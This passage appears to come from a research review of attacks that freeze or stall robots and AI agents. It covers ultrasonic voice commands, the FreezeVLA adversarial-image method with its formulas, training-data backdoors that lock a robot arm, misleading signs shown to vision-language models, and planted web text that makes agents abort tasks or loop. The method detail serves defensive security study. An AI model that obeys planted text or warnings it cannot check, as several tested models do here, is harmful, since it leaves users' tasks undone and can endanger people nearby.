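In this comparison, only InternVL became much easier to stop in conversation, while GPT-5-Nano became much harder. A fair test of the effect of conversation would need the same phrases in the same proportions with and without the earlier turns. The results do show that four turns were not enough for most of the models to learn to ignore the warnings. Steinberg and Gal recommend tests of 50 turns or more to find out whether the models ever do.

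### Is safety training to blame?

Steinberg and Gal tested one model and found little support for the idea that training chatbots to refuse dangerous requests also makes them too ready to stop. The idea seems plausible, and Gu and colleagues describe the attack as exploiting the model's safety alignment.

They used a publicly available version of Qwen3-VL-32B that someone had altered by abliteration. This method involves finding a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies refusals and editing the model's parameters to suppress it. The edited model usually complies with requests that the original would refuse. If refusal training caused the robot to stop at false warnings, the edited model should have stopped much less often.

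The edited model stopped slightly more often, in 14.5 percent of attacked trials compared with 13.8 percent for the original. Under the plain household instructions, the attack also disrupted the edited model more overall, with a net DSR of 74.8 percentage points compared with 61.1 for the original.

Under several of the defensive instructions, the edited model's net DSR was close to zero because the model took disruptive actions in 65 to 95 percent of trials even without an attack, which left little room for an attack to make things worse. The low score therefore doesn't show an improvement. Under one set of instructions, the model did better with the attack than without it. The editing seems to have damaged the model's ability to do the task, which makes any comparison with the original less reliable.

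So the mechanism that makes Qwen3-VL refuse harmful requests is probably not what makes it stop at a warning. This isn't very surprising, since refusing to help with a crime and stopping when someone shouts "stop" are different behaviors. But we can conclude much less from this result about safety training in a broader sense, because developers may also teach a model to be careful around people or to take reports of danger seriously, and removing refusals doesn't necessarily remove that training.

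Steinberg and Gal conclude that the final stage of safety training is neither necessary nor sufficient for the attack, at least in this model. Their experiment tests only whether it is necessary. Testing whether it is sufficient would require adding such training to a model that didn't already stop at warnings. They also conclude that the weakness comes from a general tendency to follow instructions, which safety training strengthens but does not create. Commands succeeded more often than reports of danger, which fits that view, but the same commands were weak in the operator's typed message, which doesn't fit it as well. Testing a version of Qwen3-VL from before it was trained to follow instructions would be more direct. Steinberg and Gal say that other model families would also need testing before anyone could generalize.

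### From a loudspeaker to the transcript

Steinberg and Gal never played their phrases aloud. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) tested part of the chain from sound to transcript with a simulated wheeled robot. A speech synthesizer read out instructions telling the robot to go to the wrong zone, and Whisper, an open speech-recognition model from OpenAI, transcribed the recordings. The robot's language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then followed two versions of the instruction in all 30 runs each and a third in 29 of 30. Whisper's transcript of the third version had a word error rate of 91.7 percent, but the language model still identified the intended destination.

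These attacks redirected the robot rather than stopping it, and Whisper received the recordings as clean audio files, not as sound played in a room. The results suggest that an attack can work even if the transcript is inaccurate. However, each recording was transcribed only once and the model's randomness setting was zero, so the 30 runs were close to repetitions of a single trial.

Dorzhiev also stopped the robot without using speech. The robot's software turned readings from a laser range sensor into a written description of the surroundings, which the language model received before choosing a movement. False readings that showed obstacles on every side made the model select "stop" in all 30 runs. It did the same when the way ahead was clear but the other seven directions appeared blocked. The attacker needed access to the robot's internal messages, and Dorzhiev concedes that anyone with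 that access could command the motors directly. The result is therefore more useful as a second example of a language model that stops because of a written report it cannot check than as a practical attack.

### Warnings that people can't hear

People who hear a false fire warning may go and look for the fire. An attacker can avoid this by sending the warning as ultrasound, which people can't hear. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) explained how phones and smart speakers can pick up spoken commands sent this way.

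The method relies on a small imperfection in microphones. Ideally, a microphone's electrical output would be proportional to the sound that reaches it, but real ones add a little of the square of the sound:

output = A·s + B·s²

Here s is the incoming sound, and A and B are constants that depend on the microphone. The attacker varies the strength of an ultrasonic tone in step with a recorded voice m, so that s = (1 + m)·cos(2πft), where f is the tone's frequency and t is time. Squaring s and multiplying by B produces some very high frequencies and a slowly varying part, B·(1 + 2m + m²)/2, which contains a copy of the voice, B·m. A filter in the device removes the high frequencies, as designed, but leaves the copy with some distortion. The speech-recognition software therefore receives something close to ordinary speech, although the attacker played no audible sound.

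Zhang and colleagues tested 16 kinds of device with seven speech-recognition systems, and their attack worked on nearly all of them. One command cut off a device's wireless connections by switching it to airplane mode, which is itself an availability attack. Range was the main limitation. The attack reached at most 175 centimeters, on an old iPhone, and some devices responded only within a few centimeters. Short, common commands were the easiest to recognize, which would suit an attacker who needs to send only a brief warning.

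In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) sent the ultrasound through a tabletop instead of the air. A vibrating component hidden under the table, costing about five dollars, controlled 15 of the 17 phones they tried and worked through three of four types of table. Through metal it worked at 30 feet (about nine meters), the length of the longest table they could get. A robot arm bolted to a metal bench is closer to this setup than a mobile robot is, but these tests were on phones.

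Voice assistants normally ignore speech until they hear a wake word, and some check whether the owner is speaking. Steinberg and Gal's robot lacks this protection because it transcribes everything said near it. A robot has to listen all the time to hear a warning from a stranger.

Later researchers have tried to overcome the limits on range and hardware. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that sends inaudible commands over long distances through solid barriers, adapting the signal to the material. It also proposes a defense that plays another inaudible signal to block such commands without affecting normal speech. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) extends the idea from voice assistants to language models that accept speech, using frequencies near the upper limit of human hearing. The attack is designed to make the models break their rules, but the same channel could carry other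 short messages. Two of the three devices examined filtered out the high frequencies before recording, so software could not use them to detect the attack.

Some newer models process sound directly, without a transcript. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) presents an attack that hides instructions in a recording by making the changes sound like natural echo. An operator who checks transcripts for false warnings might find nothing suspicious. *Phantom Menace* (2025) examines how attackers could use lasers, electromagnetic interference and ultrasound against the cameras and microphones of robots controlled by VLAs. None of this work tested whether an inaudible safety warning stops a robot, so the combination that Steinberg and Gal describe remains a reasonable guess.

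### From the simulation to a working robot

Steinberg and Gal argue that the model making the decision would be the same on a physical robot as in their simulation. That is a fair reason to test models this way, but the software around the model could be different. A real robot might discard unclear speech, give the model its motor temperatures, or resume work by itself a few seconds after a stop. The simulation also used generated still images, whereas a real camera would keep showing a kitchen with no fire.

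Newer models have replaced all four models in the study. It's hard to predict whether they would resist the attack better, since a more capable model might be more likely to discount a warning with no clear source, or more cautious about ignoring one. The four models differed widely, which is a reason not to assume either outcome.

No independent replication appears to have been published by early October 2026. Dorzhiev's experiments are the closest, but they used different models and attacks, and the speech experiments had a different aim. A useful replication would play the phrases aloud to a physical robot and measure how much of its work the robot still finished.

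## How can a slightly altered image freeze a robot?

A VLA doesn't choose from a list of named actions that includes "stop", so the attack on the household robot doesn't carry over directly. But some VLAs have an output that means "no more movement", and an attacker can try to alter the camera image so that the model produces it whatever the user asked for. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this in September 2025 with an attack called FreezeVLA. On average, 76.2 percent of their altered images froze the three VLAs they tested. They measured this on single images rather than on robots at work, and it's unclear which version of one of the models they attacked.

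### What a budget of 4/255 allows

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, calculated to make a model fail. In a digital color image, each pixel has three values from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Wang and colleagues set the perturbation's budget, the most any value can change, at 4, so a red value of 100 could become anything from 96 to 104. Researchers usually rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, which makes the budget 4/255, or about 1.6 percent of the full range. Most people would find it hard to see a change this small.

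The budget limits how far each value can move, but the attacker can shift every value at once. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for such models, has about 150,000 values. A white-box attacker can use the model's parameters to calculate a gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each value would make a chosen output more likely. Shifting one value does almost nothing, but shifting all of them in the directions the gradient indicates can change the output completely.

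Random changes of the same size mostly cancel each other out. In Wang and colleagues' tests, random noise never froze two of the models, SpatialVLA and π0, but it froze the third, OpenVLA, on 8.3 percent of images.

### Making one image work for many instructions

The attack tries to maximize the probability of the token that stops the robot, whether that is an end-of-sequence token or OpenVLA's "do nothing" token. Wang and colleagues call either one the freeze token.

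The attacker doesn't know the user's instruction in advance. Because the instruction also affects the output, a perturbation calculated for "put the bowl on the plate" might fail if the user asks the robot to open a drawer. FreezeVLA therefore starts with 20 reference instructions, either drawn at random from other datasets or generated from the image by OpenAI's o3 model. The attack then alternates between two searches.

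The inner search rewrites the instructions to make freezing less likely. In each instruction, it uses the gradient to find the word with the most influence on the freeze token and replaces it with a synonym from WordNet, a database of English words. It keeps the new word unless it makes freezing more likely. It does this ten times for every instruction.

The outer search changes the image so that it freezes the model even on the rewritten instructions. It adds up the gradients for all 20, moves each pixel value by 1/255 in the direction that makes freezing more likely, and trims any change that exceeds the budget back to the limit. Both searches then repeat from the new image and instructions, for 100 rounds in total.

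Some of the rewritten instructions make little sense. In one, "scale" became "weighing machine" and eventually "see cable car", and in another, a "wicker hoop" became a "wickerwork bankroll". These instructions are used only to build the image. Wang and colleagues tested the finished images with ordinary instructions.

The procedure requires a lot of computation. As published, it tries 10 × 20 × 100 = 20,000 word replacements for a single image, and Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on a cluster of 32 data-center GPUs. An attacker would struggle to repeat the procedure for every new frame from a moving camera.

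### The objective, with consistent signs

We can write both searches as one formula. Let x be the original image, x′ the altered image and p an instruction. The loss is

L(x′, p) = −log Pr(freeze | x′, p)

The loss is high when freezing is unlikely. With natural logarithms, it is about 4.6 when the freeze token has a probability of 1 percent and about 0.1 when the probability is 90 percent. The inner search raises the loss by changing the words, and the outer search lowers it by changing the image:

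min over x′ of Σ (p in P) max (p* in Syn(p)) L(x′, p*), with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here P is the set of reference instructions, Syn(p) contains the versions of p that synonyms can produce, and ε is the budget. To lower the loss, the outer search has to step against the gradient g of the summed loss:

x′ ← clip(x′ − α · sign(g))

The step size α is 1/255, and "clip" trims the result to the budget.

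The signs in Wang and colleagues' paper are inconsistent. Their overall objective minimizes the loss over images, as above, but their update formula and algorithm add the step instead of subtracting it, which would make freezing less likely with the loss defined here. Adding would be correct if L were the log-probability of freezing, without the minus sign, but then the "min" and "max" in the objective would have to be swapped. The error is probably only in the notation, since an attack that moved the image in the wrong direction could hardly have achieved the reported success rates.

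### How often the images worked

Wang and colleagues used four task suites, with ten instructions each, from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks such as putting a wine bottle on a rack. The table gives the average ASR over the four suites, with a budget of 4/255.

| Attack | SpatialVLA (%) | OpenVLA (%) | π0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| One reference instruction | 20.1 | 17.0 | 2.5 |
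| 20 random instructions | 49.0 | 92.0 | 25.4 |
| 20 instructions from o3 | 70.1 | 93.4 | 49.1 |
| FreezeVLA, random instructions | 65.1 | 93.2 | 54.2 |
| FreezeVLA, instructions from o3 | 73.3 | 95.4 | 59.8 |

Except for the random-noise row, the rows without FreezeVLA use a standard gradient attack with no inner search. Wang and colleagues say that FreezeVLA beats existing baselines by 53.2, 78.4 and 57.3 percentage points on the three models, but those margins are over the standard attack with one instruction. FreezeVLA beats the standard attack with 20 instructions from o3 by only 3.2, 2.0 and 10.7 points.

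So most of the improvement comes from building the image against many instructions, not from the min-max search. On OpenVLA, the plain attack with random instructions already succeeds 92.0 percent of the time, so the search can add little. The search is more useful when the reference instructions are poor. With random instructions, it raises the attack success rate by 16.1 points on SpatialVLA and 28.8 points on π0.

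Wang and colleagues also varied the number of reference instructions on SpatialVLA. Going from 1 to 20 random instructions raised FreezeVLA's average ASR from 20.0 to 65.1 percent, with most of the gain coming from the first ten. With only one instruction, FreezeVLA did no better than the standard attack, which achieved 20.1 percent. Rewriting a single instruction therefore seems to be no substitute for having several different ones, perhaps because replacing one word with a synonym changes the request less than giving a new task does.

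The budget matters just as much. At 1/255, FreezeVLA almost never froze SpatialVLA. At 8/255 and 16/255, it succeeded more than 95 percent of the time on average, and the choice of instructions made much less difference. The main results use a budget between these extremes, where a small increase or decrease can change the ASR a great deal.

Two details of the tests make the results harder to interpret. First, Wang and colleagues give no freeze rate for unaltered images. This matters most for OpenVLA, which may sometimes output "do nothing" without any attack, since random noise froze it with 16.2 percent of images in one suite. Second, the reference instructions from o3 resemble the test instructions and often mention the same objects. For example, one reference instruction involves putting a moka pot on a burner, and a test instruction asks the robot to put two moka pots on the stove. This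 overlap is realistic, because an attacker who can see the kitchen can guess what the user might want, but the tests provide less evidence about requests the attacker wouldn't expect.

### Which π0 did the attack freeze?

The result for π0 has a more basic problem. Wang and colleagues write that π0 ends an action chunk with an end-of-sequence token, but their appendix lists the model as having "continuous diffusion policy heads", which don't produce movements as tokens.

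*FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the standard π0 generates actions. The model starts with random numbers and adjusts them in small steps until they form a complete action chunk. At each step, it calculates which direction to move them. Every run produces a full chunk, so there is no token that could end the movement early.

Another version of π0, called π0-FAST, does produce movements as tokens. Wang and colleagues cite the paper that introduced its method for doing this, so they may have attacked this version and described it wrongly in the appendix. Or they may have measured an end-of-sequence token from the language part of the standard model, which wouldn't necessarily stop the arm. Until someone settles this, the 59.8 percent is weak evidence that the attack can freeze a robot running the standard π0. The 76.2 percent average includes this figure, and the other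 two models alone average about 84 percent.

### A frozen image is not yet a frozen robot

Wang and colleagues altered individual images from LIBERO's validation data, gave each one to the model with its original instruction, and measured the share that froze it. They don't describe any test in which the model controlled a simulated arm through a whole task under attack, so an ASR of 95.4 percent doesn't mean that the robot would fail 95.4 percent of its tasks.

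The failure rate for whole tasks could be higher or lower. A robot makes many decisions during a task, and if the attack missed one in twenty at random, the arm would move forward slowly and might eventually finish. But consecutive camera images are very similar, so the attack might instead freeze the robot completely in some scenes and fail throughout others.

Wang and colleagues argue that a freeze should last once it begins. A perturbation fits one particular image, and a frozen robot's next image is almost the same as the last one, so the perturbation still fits. If an attack instead makes the arm move wrongly, the arm appears somewhere else in the next image, and a camera mounted on the arm sees a different view altogether, so the old perturbation may stop working.

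This argument is sensible but assumes that nothing else in the scene changes. A person walking past or a cloud covering the sun would alter the image even if the robot stayed still. By the same reasoning, a single movement that gets past the attack changes the view and might free the robot. A test in a running control loop would show how long freezes last and wouldn't need a physical robot.

The attacker also has to keep adding the perturbation to the camera's data. Li and colleagues describe HitM, an attack on object detectors that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. Gu and colleagues mention that a compromised sensor driver could apply a fixed pattern to everything a sensor records, though nobody has demonstrated this. With this much access, cutting off the camera might be easier, but a robot may well detect a dead camera, whereas the altered image looks normal.

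### Freezing a robot through its training data

The clearest demonstration on a physical robot uses a backdoor instead of an altered image. A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker trains into a model and later sets off with a trigger. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026) trained a small open-source VLA to make a low-cost robot arm, the SO-101, pick up a Lego brick and place it on a black square.

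The normal training data consisted of 320 recorded demonstrations. To make a poisoned demonstration, Bühler and Schutera took an ordinary one and repeated its first camera image throughout. They put a trigger word in front of the instruction and replaced every movement with one fixed joint position. The model could learn from these examples to go to that position and stay there whenever the trigger word appeared.

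The experiment compared three models, trained with zero, one and three poisoned demonstrations, in 120 trials each. In each trial, the arm had 30 seconds to place the brick. Without the trigger word, all three models succeeded about half the time, so ordinary use would not have revealed the backdoor. The model trained on three poisoned demonstrations failed in all 90 trials that included the trigger word, and the arm locked into the fixed position. The word had always come first in training, but it also worked in the middle or at the end of the instruction.

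The trigger word cut the success rate of the model with one poisoned demonstration to 6.7 percent, but the arm kept moving in roughly the right way without completing the task. Even the clean model's success rate dropped to 27.8 percent when the unfamiliar word appeared, so 27.8 percent is a fairer baseline for the attack than 50 percent.

Bühler and Schutera point out that hobbyists and laboratories share robot recordings through open platforms, where nobody guarantees that contributors are honest. They poisoned about 1 percent of their own training data, and the same share of one community collection would be about 230 recordings. An attacker could need far fewer, because in research they cite on language models, the number of poisoned samples needed stayed nearly constant as the models grew. They tested only one task, one robot and one trigger word, so neither estimate is reliable yet.

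The attacker also has to get the trigger word into the user's instruction, which An and colleagues consider unrealistic. This might be easier if the robot takes spoken instructions from anyone nearby. An and colleagues instead use objects as triggers, such as an upside-down cup, an open drawer or a potted plant in the background. Their attacker retrains a published model and re-releases it as an improved version.

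They designed the attack for models like the standard π0, which have no freeze token. During normal training, such a model sees mixtures of random noise N and a correct action chunk A:

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)N

As τ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture changes from pure noise to the finished movement. The model learns to output the direction A − N, which leads from the noise to the movement. The attacker trains it to output A* − N instead when the trigger object is in view, where A* is a fixed pose repeated throughout the chunk. An and colleagues call this "pose-locking". They change only the early part of the process, from τ = 0 to 0.4, and argue that the initial error grows over the remaining steps.

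A robot that jerks into a fixed pose would attract attention. An and colleagues therefore add a term to the training that keeps the model's calculated steps close to their normal size, so the arm moves at an ordinary speed. If the fixed pose is the robot's usual resting position, people might well think it has finished its work.

Other backdoors cause wrong movements instead of freezing the robot. *TMT* (2026), which proposes a method for detecting backdoors while a robot is running, illustrates three: one makes the arm move away from the objects, another makes it take the wrong object, and the third opens the gripper mid-task. *AttackVLA* (2025) presents a backdoor that makes the robot perform a long series of movements chosen by the attacker. Locking the arm in place is simpler because the model has to learn only one position.

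### Can a printed patch do the same?

FreezeVLA's perturbation would be hard to print and put in front of a camera, because ordinary changes in lighting could easily obscure differences of 4 in 255 in pixel values. Physical attacks normally use a patch, which covers a small part of the scene but can have any colors and patterns.

Patches can make robots fail without freezing them. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports a test with a printed patch, 18 centimeters on each side, near a physical robot arm running OpenVLA. The arm's success rate fell from 72 to 12 percent on one task and from 58 to 8 percent on another because it mishandled objects.

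Research on patches has also moved away from white-box access, which FreezeVLA still needs. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, designed patches to work on VLAs whose architecture the attacker doesn't know. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) describes a patch that the attacker calculates on one robot model and then uses against others. The patch disturbs the model's internal signals just before they become movements. Developers often build a VLA from an existing VLM, and the attack in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) needs only that VLM to make the patch.

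These methods could perhaps be adapted to freeze a robot. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, a separate team, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), designed patch attacks with several goals, including making the robot follow a particular path. The attacker in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) also picks a target action, and can make the patch either from the model's parameters or just by submitting inputs and observing the model's predicted movements. If the target were zero movement, a successful patch would freeze the robot, and making it would not require access to the parameters. Nobody appears to have published a demonstration of this.

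Attackers without access to the model have come closer to causing a standstill by using physical obstacles. In *Occluding the Solution Space* (2026), the attacker studies which positions the arm can reach and places obstacles there. Three obstacles cut OpenVLA's success rate to zero and that of π0.5, a successor to π0, to 14.2 percent. Five obstacles cut π0.5's rate to zero. The robots often slowed and hesitated near an obstacle, drifted into it, and ended up stuck or swinging back and forth. Because the obstacles are physically in the way, the attack is closer to blocking a robot's path than to deceiving it.

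### Attacks that make the robot move wrongly

Most attacks on VLAs make the robot act incorrectly rather than freeze. Gu and colleagues classify two examples, EDPA and MAVLA, as integrity attacks. EDPA, the patch attack mentioned earlier, makes the robot repeat incorrect movements. Like EDPA, MAVLA breaks the link between image and instruction, but it coordinates changes to several kinds of input.

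Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, used altered images to try to make robots act dangerously. They based their definition of danger on ISO/TS 15066, an international standard for robots that work alongside people. Violations include bringing a sharp tool too close to a person, moving too fast, or touching a forbidden object. The images caused violations in 52 percent of cases in the most serious category, 67 percent in the next and 50 percent in the least serious. The attacks targeted two models, ACT and Baku, that were not in Wang and colleagues' study.

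Making a robot move dangerously takes more planning than freezing it. An arm may need many small movements to bring a knife close to a person, and each must follow from the one before. Huang and colleagues therefore use another model, the "attack leader", to turn the long-term goal into a separate target for every camera image. FreezeVLA doesn't need this planning because its target is always the same token.

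The two kinds of attack also depend differently on the loop between camera and arm. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that small errors can grow as they pass through perception, decision and movement. An attack that causes wrong movements can benefit from this, since each mistake may put the robot in a less familiar position. A freeze benefits from the loop only because the robot stays still, which keeps the camera's view the same.

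Huang and colleagues write that an attack that merely stalls a robot may not violate safety, because they define safety in terms of distance, speed and contact. One operating mode in the standard requires the robot to stop when a person enters its workspace. Wang and colleagues regard inaction as equally serious, but their examples are an interrupted operation and a vehicle that stops suddenly, where someone depends on the movement continuing. For an arm sorting parcels behind a fence, Huang and colleagues' view is more convincing.

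### Why changing the words may not be enough

An attacker who can't alter the image might change the instruction instead. *SABER* (2026) describes a black-box attack that makes small, plausible edits to the user's instruction. Wu, Shi and colleagues trained a language model to choose the edits, using the robot's resulting behavior as feedback. Across six VLAs on LIBERO, the edits reduced task success by 20.6 percent, made movement sequences 55 percent longer and increased constraint violations by 33 percent. The longer sequences are a mild availability attack, since the robot keeps working but takes more steps than it needs.

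Stopping a VLA completely with words may be much harder. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested what robots do when the instruction is missing, meaningless or impossible. On two versions of GR00T, a VLA from Nvidia, the instruction determined which task the robot carried out but not whether it started moving. Adding a sentence that told the robot not to move if it had no task didn't stop any of the six trained models in the study. After retraining on inputs that contained no task, the robot no longer completed tasks that nobody had asked for, but it didn't reliably keep still.

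This is almost the opposite of the household robot in Steinberg and Gal's simulation, which one shouted word could stop. It also fits An and colleagues' observation that VLAs tend to depend more on what they see than on small changes in wording. An attacker who wants to freeze a VLA-controlled robot therefore has good reason to target the image or the training data. In an emergency, an operator's written order to stay still may not stop the robot either.

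## How can text on a sign, a web page or a screen stop an agent?

Text may do little to stop a VLA, but many other robots and software agents make decisions with a language model that has to read its surroundings, and an attacker can place text there. Sometimes the model treats the text as an instruction and gives up, repeats itself or does something else. In other cases the model reads the text correctly, but the error occurs in the ordinary software around it.

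### Why a model obeys what it reads

A VLM doesn't keep the user's request and the camera image apart. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, a study of signs that mislead robots, describe the usual design with a short formula:

y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))

Here p is the written prompt and I is the image. One component, f_v, turns the image into numbers, and another, f_t, does the same for the prompt. The language model f_l then combines the two sets of numbers to produce the answer y. The formula gives the prompt no more authority than words in the image. Developers can train a model to put the user's request first, but this is a learned tendency that the software does not enforce.

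A robot that ignored all written instructions would resist this attack, but it would be of little use on a road, where cars have to obey stop signs. Burbano and colleagues point to videos of self-driving cars struggling with road workers who hold up signs. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), the slides for a conference talk on the same work, adds that legitimate signs don't always stay in one place. A list of approved signs and locations would therefore miss some. Accepting instructions only from known people could work in a household but not on a public street.

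Web agents have the same problem. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the pages these agents read include comments and advertisements, so an attacker may only need to post a comment.

### Signs in front of a camera

Burbano and colleagues looked for signs that would reliably change a VLM's decision. Their attacker doesn't know the model's parameters, but knows the developer's prompt and can submit test images. A language model first proposes short phrases and learns from the ones that fail. A search program then tries the phrases in different colors, keeps the combinations that work best and tries more like them. Each sign has to work on several images, because the attacker can't know exactly what the camera will capture.

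The tests used two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller open model InternVL2.5 8B, on three tasks. In the first, a drone making an emergency landing must choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. The second uses DriveLM, a driving system that queries the model about six camera images before selecting a command. In the third, a drone running the CloudTrack program searches for a particular police car. The table gives results for images that were not used to design the signs.

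| Task | Outcome the attacker wanted | GPT-4o, no sign (%) | GPT-4o, sign (%) | InternVL, no sign (%) | InternVL, sign (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | Land on the crowded roof | 0.0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| DriveLM | Select a command chosen by the attacker | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| CloudTrack | Follow the wrong car | 0.0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |

The columns without a sign matter a lot for InternVL because it often made the attacker's preferred choice even without one. On DriveLM, the sign increased the rate of that choice by only about 18 percentage points.

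On the images used to design the signs, the CloudTrack attack succeeded 92.0 percent of the time with GPT-4o and 92.5 percent with InternVL. The paper's introduction gives 95.5 percent, which doesn't match its results, and the slides by Burbano and colleagues give 92 percent. In a different experiment, a simulated drone flew the whole landing. It chose the safe roof in every run without a sign, but with a sign it chose the hazardous one, again in 92 percent of runs.

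In almost all of these attacks, the agent takes an unsafe or mistaken action rather than stopping. The drone still lands, and the search drone still follows a car. Only the DriveLM experiments included "stop" among the attacker's commands, and the main results combine it with commands to proceed and turn. For GPT-4o, signs meant to make the car proceed worked 84.2 percent of the time, compared with 81.8 percent for all commands together, so the other commands probably worked less often. Burbano and colleagues list slowing or aborting a mission among the attacker's aims. Their opening illustration shows a hypothetical police drone that might read a sign, abandon its search and reboot in mid-air.

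In the physical tests, signs led models to choose to proceed when they should have stopped, which is the opposite of a denial-of-action attack. A small robotic car faced a second one blocking its way, and the model was supposed to stop the first car. With a printed sign on the obstacle, GPT-4o chose to proceed in 87.8 percent of cases, up from 4.3 percent without a sign. With the sign to one side, the rate was 92.5 percent. InternVL chose to proceed in 54.3 percent of cases with the sign on the obstacle and 42.1 percent with it to one side, up from 17.4 percent without a sign. These figures come from photographs taken from the robot's point of view in varying light. In one explanation, GPT-4o mentioned the risk of a collision and then cited the sign as a reason to think moving forward was safe.

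A sign ordering the car to stop would plausibly work at least as well, since the model wouldn't have to disregard a visible danger. Steinberg and Gal's spoken commands also suggest this. But an improvised sign might well fail. On the landing task with GPT-4o, good phrases succeeded only 25.5 percent of the time in plain colors, compared with 72.8 percent after the color search. Poor phrases succeeded 6.3 percent of the time even in the best colors.

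### Web pages that end a task or keep it from ending

Shapira and colleagues tested attacks on availability more directly. They built a harmless-looking travel website where visitors could post comments and pictures, planted instructions there, and asked web agents to do ordinary things such as summarizing a page. Two of their nine kinds of attack are availability attacks:

- In task abortion, the planted text persuades the agent that it has finished or must give up. It might claim, for example, that the site has suffered an error and that nobody should trust the page any longer.
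- In an infinite loop, the text gives the agent a reason to repeat an action forever, such as reloading a page until some missing content appears.

The attacker needs no password, and the agent needs no special permissions. The study covered four agents. Do Browser runs as an extension in the user's own browser, Browser Use opens a fresh browser on the user's computer, and OpenOperator and OpenAI's Operator run on remote machines.

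In the clearest demonstration, a picture on the travel site contained the instructions. OpenOperator read them, reloaded the page repeatedly for several minutes, and crashed.

Shapira and colleagues report success rates only for Browser Use, which they ran on different language models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Denial-of-service and phishing attacks succeeded in 90 to 100 percent of the 20 trials for each combination of attack and model. This result combines task abortion with infinite loops, so we can't tell which worked better. The evidence for the other three agents consists of individual demonstrations. The researchers report that loops also worked on Operator if the user had asked it to handle the whole task alone.

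Their planted text is usually worded as help with the user's task, rather than as an order to ignore the agent's instructions. Operator issued fewer warnings and asked for confirmation less often when the text was worded as a recommendation than as an order. But on the household robot, orders worked better than reports of danger. The best wording for an attacker may depend on whether anything checks the text for commands.

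Task abortion is harder to defend against than most of the other attacks in the study. Asking the user to confirm sensitive actions can keep an agent from turning on a camera, but closing a page isn't a sensitive action, and Shapira and colleagues don't list confirmation as a defense against either availability attack. A step limit or a rule against repeating the same action can end a loop, although an attacker might get around the rule with small variations, and the rule could block legitimate retries. Neither helps when an agent gives up too early. That leaves general measures, such as software that detects planted instructions, extra training, or asking several models and following the majority. None of these can forbid the agent to give up altogether, because some pages really are broken.

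### Words that break the software around the model

Some text stops an agent even though the model interprets it correctly. In *Systematic Categorization, Construction and Evaluation of New Attacks against Multi-modal Mobile GUI* (2024), Yang, Lin and colleagues demonstrated this with a method they called string injection. They tested it on early agents that operate phone apps, using a virtual phone and two real ones.

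One version targets how an agent reads the screen. AutoDroid, one of the agents in the study, converts the screen into a text list and marks the end of each item with a fixed sequence of characters. An attacker can publish an app with that sequence in its name. The list then breaks in the wrong place, and the agent can't recognize any app after that point and reports that it can't find the app the user wanted.

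The other version targets the step that turns the model's output into an action. The model writes its chosen action as text, and an ordinary program searches that text for the name of an action it can carry out. One of those names means the task is finished. The attacker's app or website displays a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle meant to tell people from machines, whose answer is that word. The model solves the puzzle and correctly decides to type the answer, but the program finds the word in the model's text, treats it as a stop command and ends the task.

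This is an ordinary software fault. The program confuses data with commands, much as a badly written website might run part of a visitor's form entry as a database command. A more capable model wouldn't help, because the fault is in the program rather than the model. Yang and colleagues propose two simple repairs. Developers can write a stricter rule for separating an action from its text, or have the program look for the stop command only after ruling out every other action.

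Another of their attacks exploits a fault in the agent's perception rather than in its program. The attacker distributes a wallpaper with the name of a popular app written in an empty area. An agent asked to open that app taps the wallpaper instead, sees that nothing has happened and taps again. The table compares the two attacks.

| Phone agent | Misleading word on the wallpaper: ASR (%) | String injection: ASR (%) |
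|---|---|---|
| AutoDroid and VisionTasker | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| MobileAgent | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| MobileAgent with long-term memory | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| MobileAgent-v2 | 92.3 | 0.0 |
| AppAgent | 0.0 | 100.0 |

AppAgent resisted the wallpaper completely because it numbers the items on the screen that a user can tap, but it had no protection against string injection. MobileAgent-v2 defeated string injection by checking for the stop command last, but it was vulnerable to the wallpaper. Although a second model reviews each step and could detect that tapping the wallpaper had failed, the retries usually failed too because the agent's text-recognition software kept returning the same wrong location. Fixing one of these faults therefore may not fix the other.

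Yang and colleagues also tried prompt injection on a large collection of recorded phone tasks. Giving MobileAgent a long-term memory raised the success rate of one availability attack from 87.9 to 98.0 percent and of another from 90.1 to 95.6 percent. The agent with memory was more likely to notice small text on the screen and follow it. These rates count any wrong action as a successful attack, so they don't show how often the agent stopped.

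### Two agents waiting for each other

Developers increasingly divide web tasks among several agents, such as one that shops and one that does research. An attacker can stop the work by getting the agents to pass a task around in a circle. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) calls its version of this attack the Telephone Loop.

In the experiment, the user wants to read customer reviews before buying a product. The shopping agent follows a planted link to a fake review site, which asks for the agent's role and claims that a second agent must help with verification. The shopping agent delegates the verification to the research agent and waits for the result. The research agent then opens another of the attacker's sites, which says that the shopping agent must first complete an unfinished survey. If the research agent passes the survey to the shopping agent, each agent waits for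 the other.

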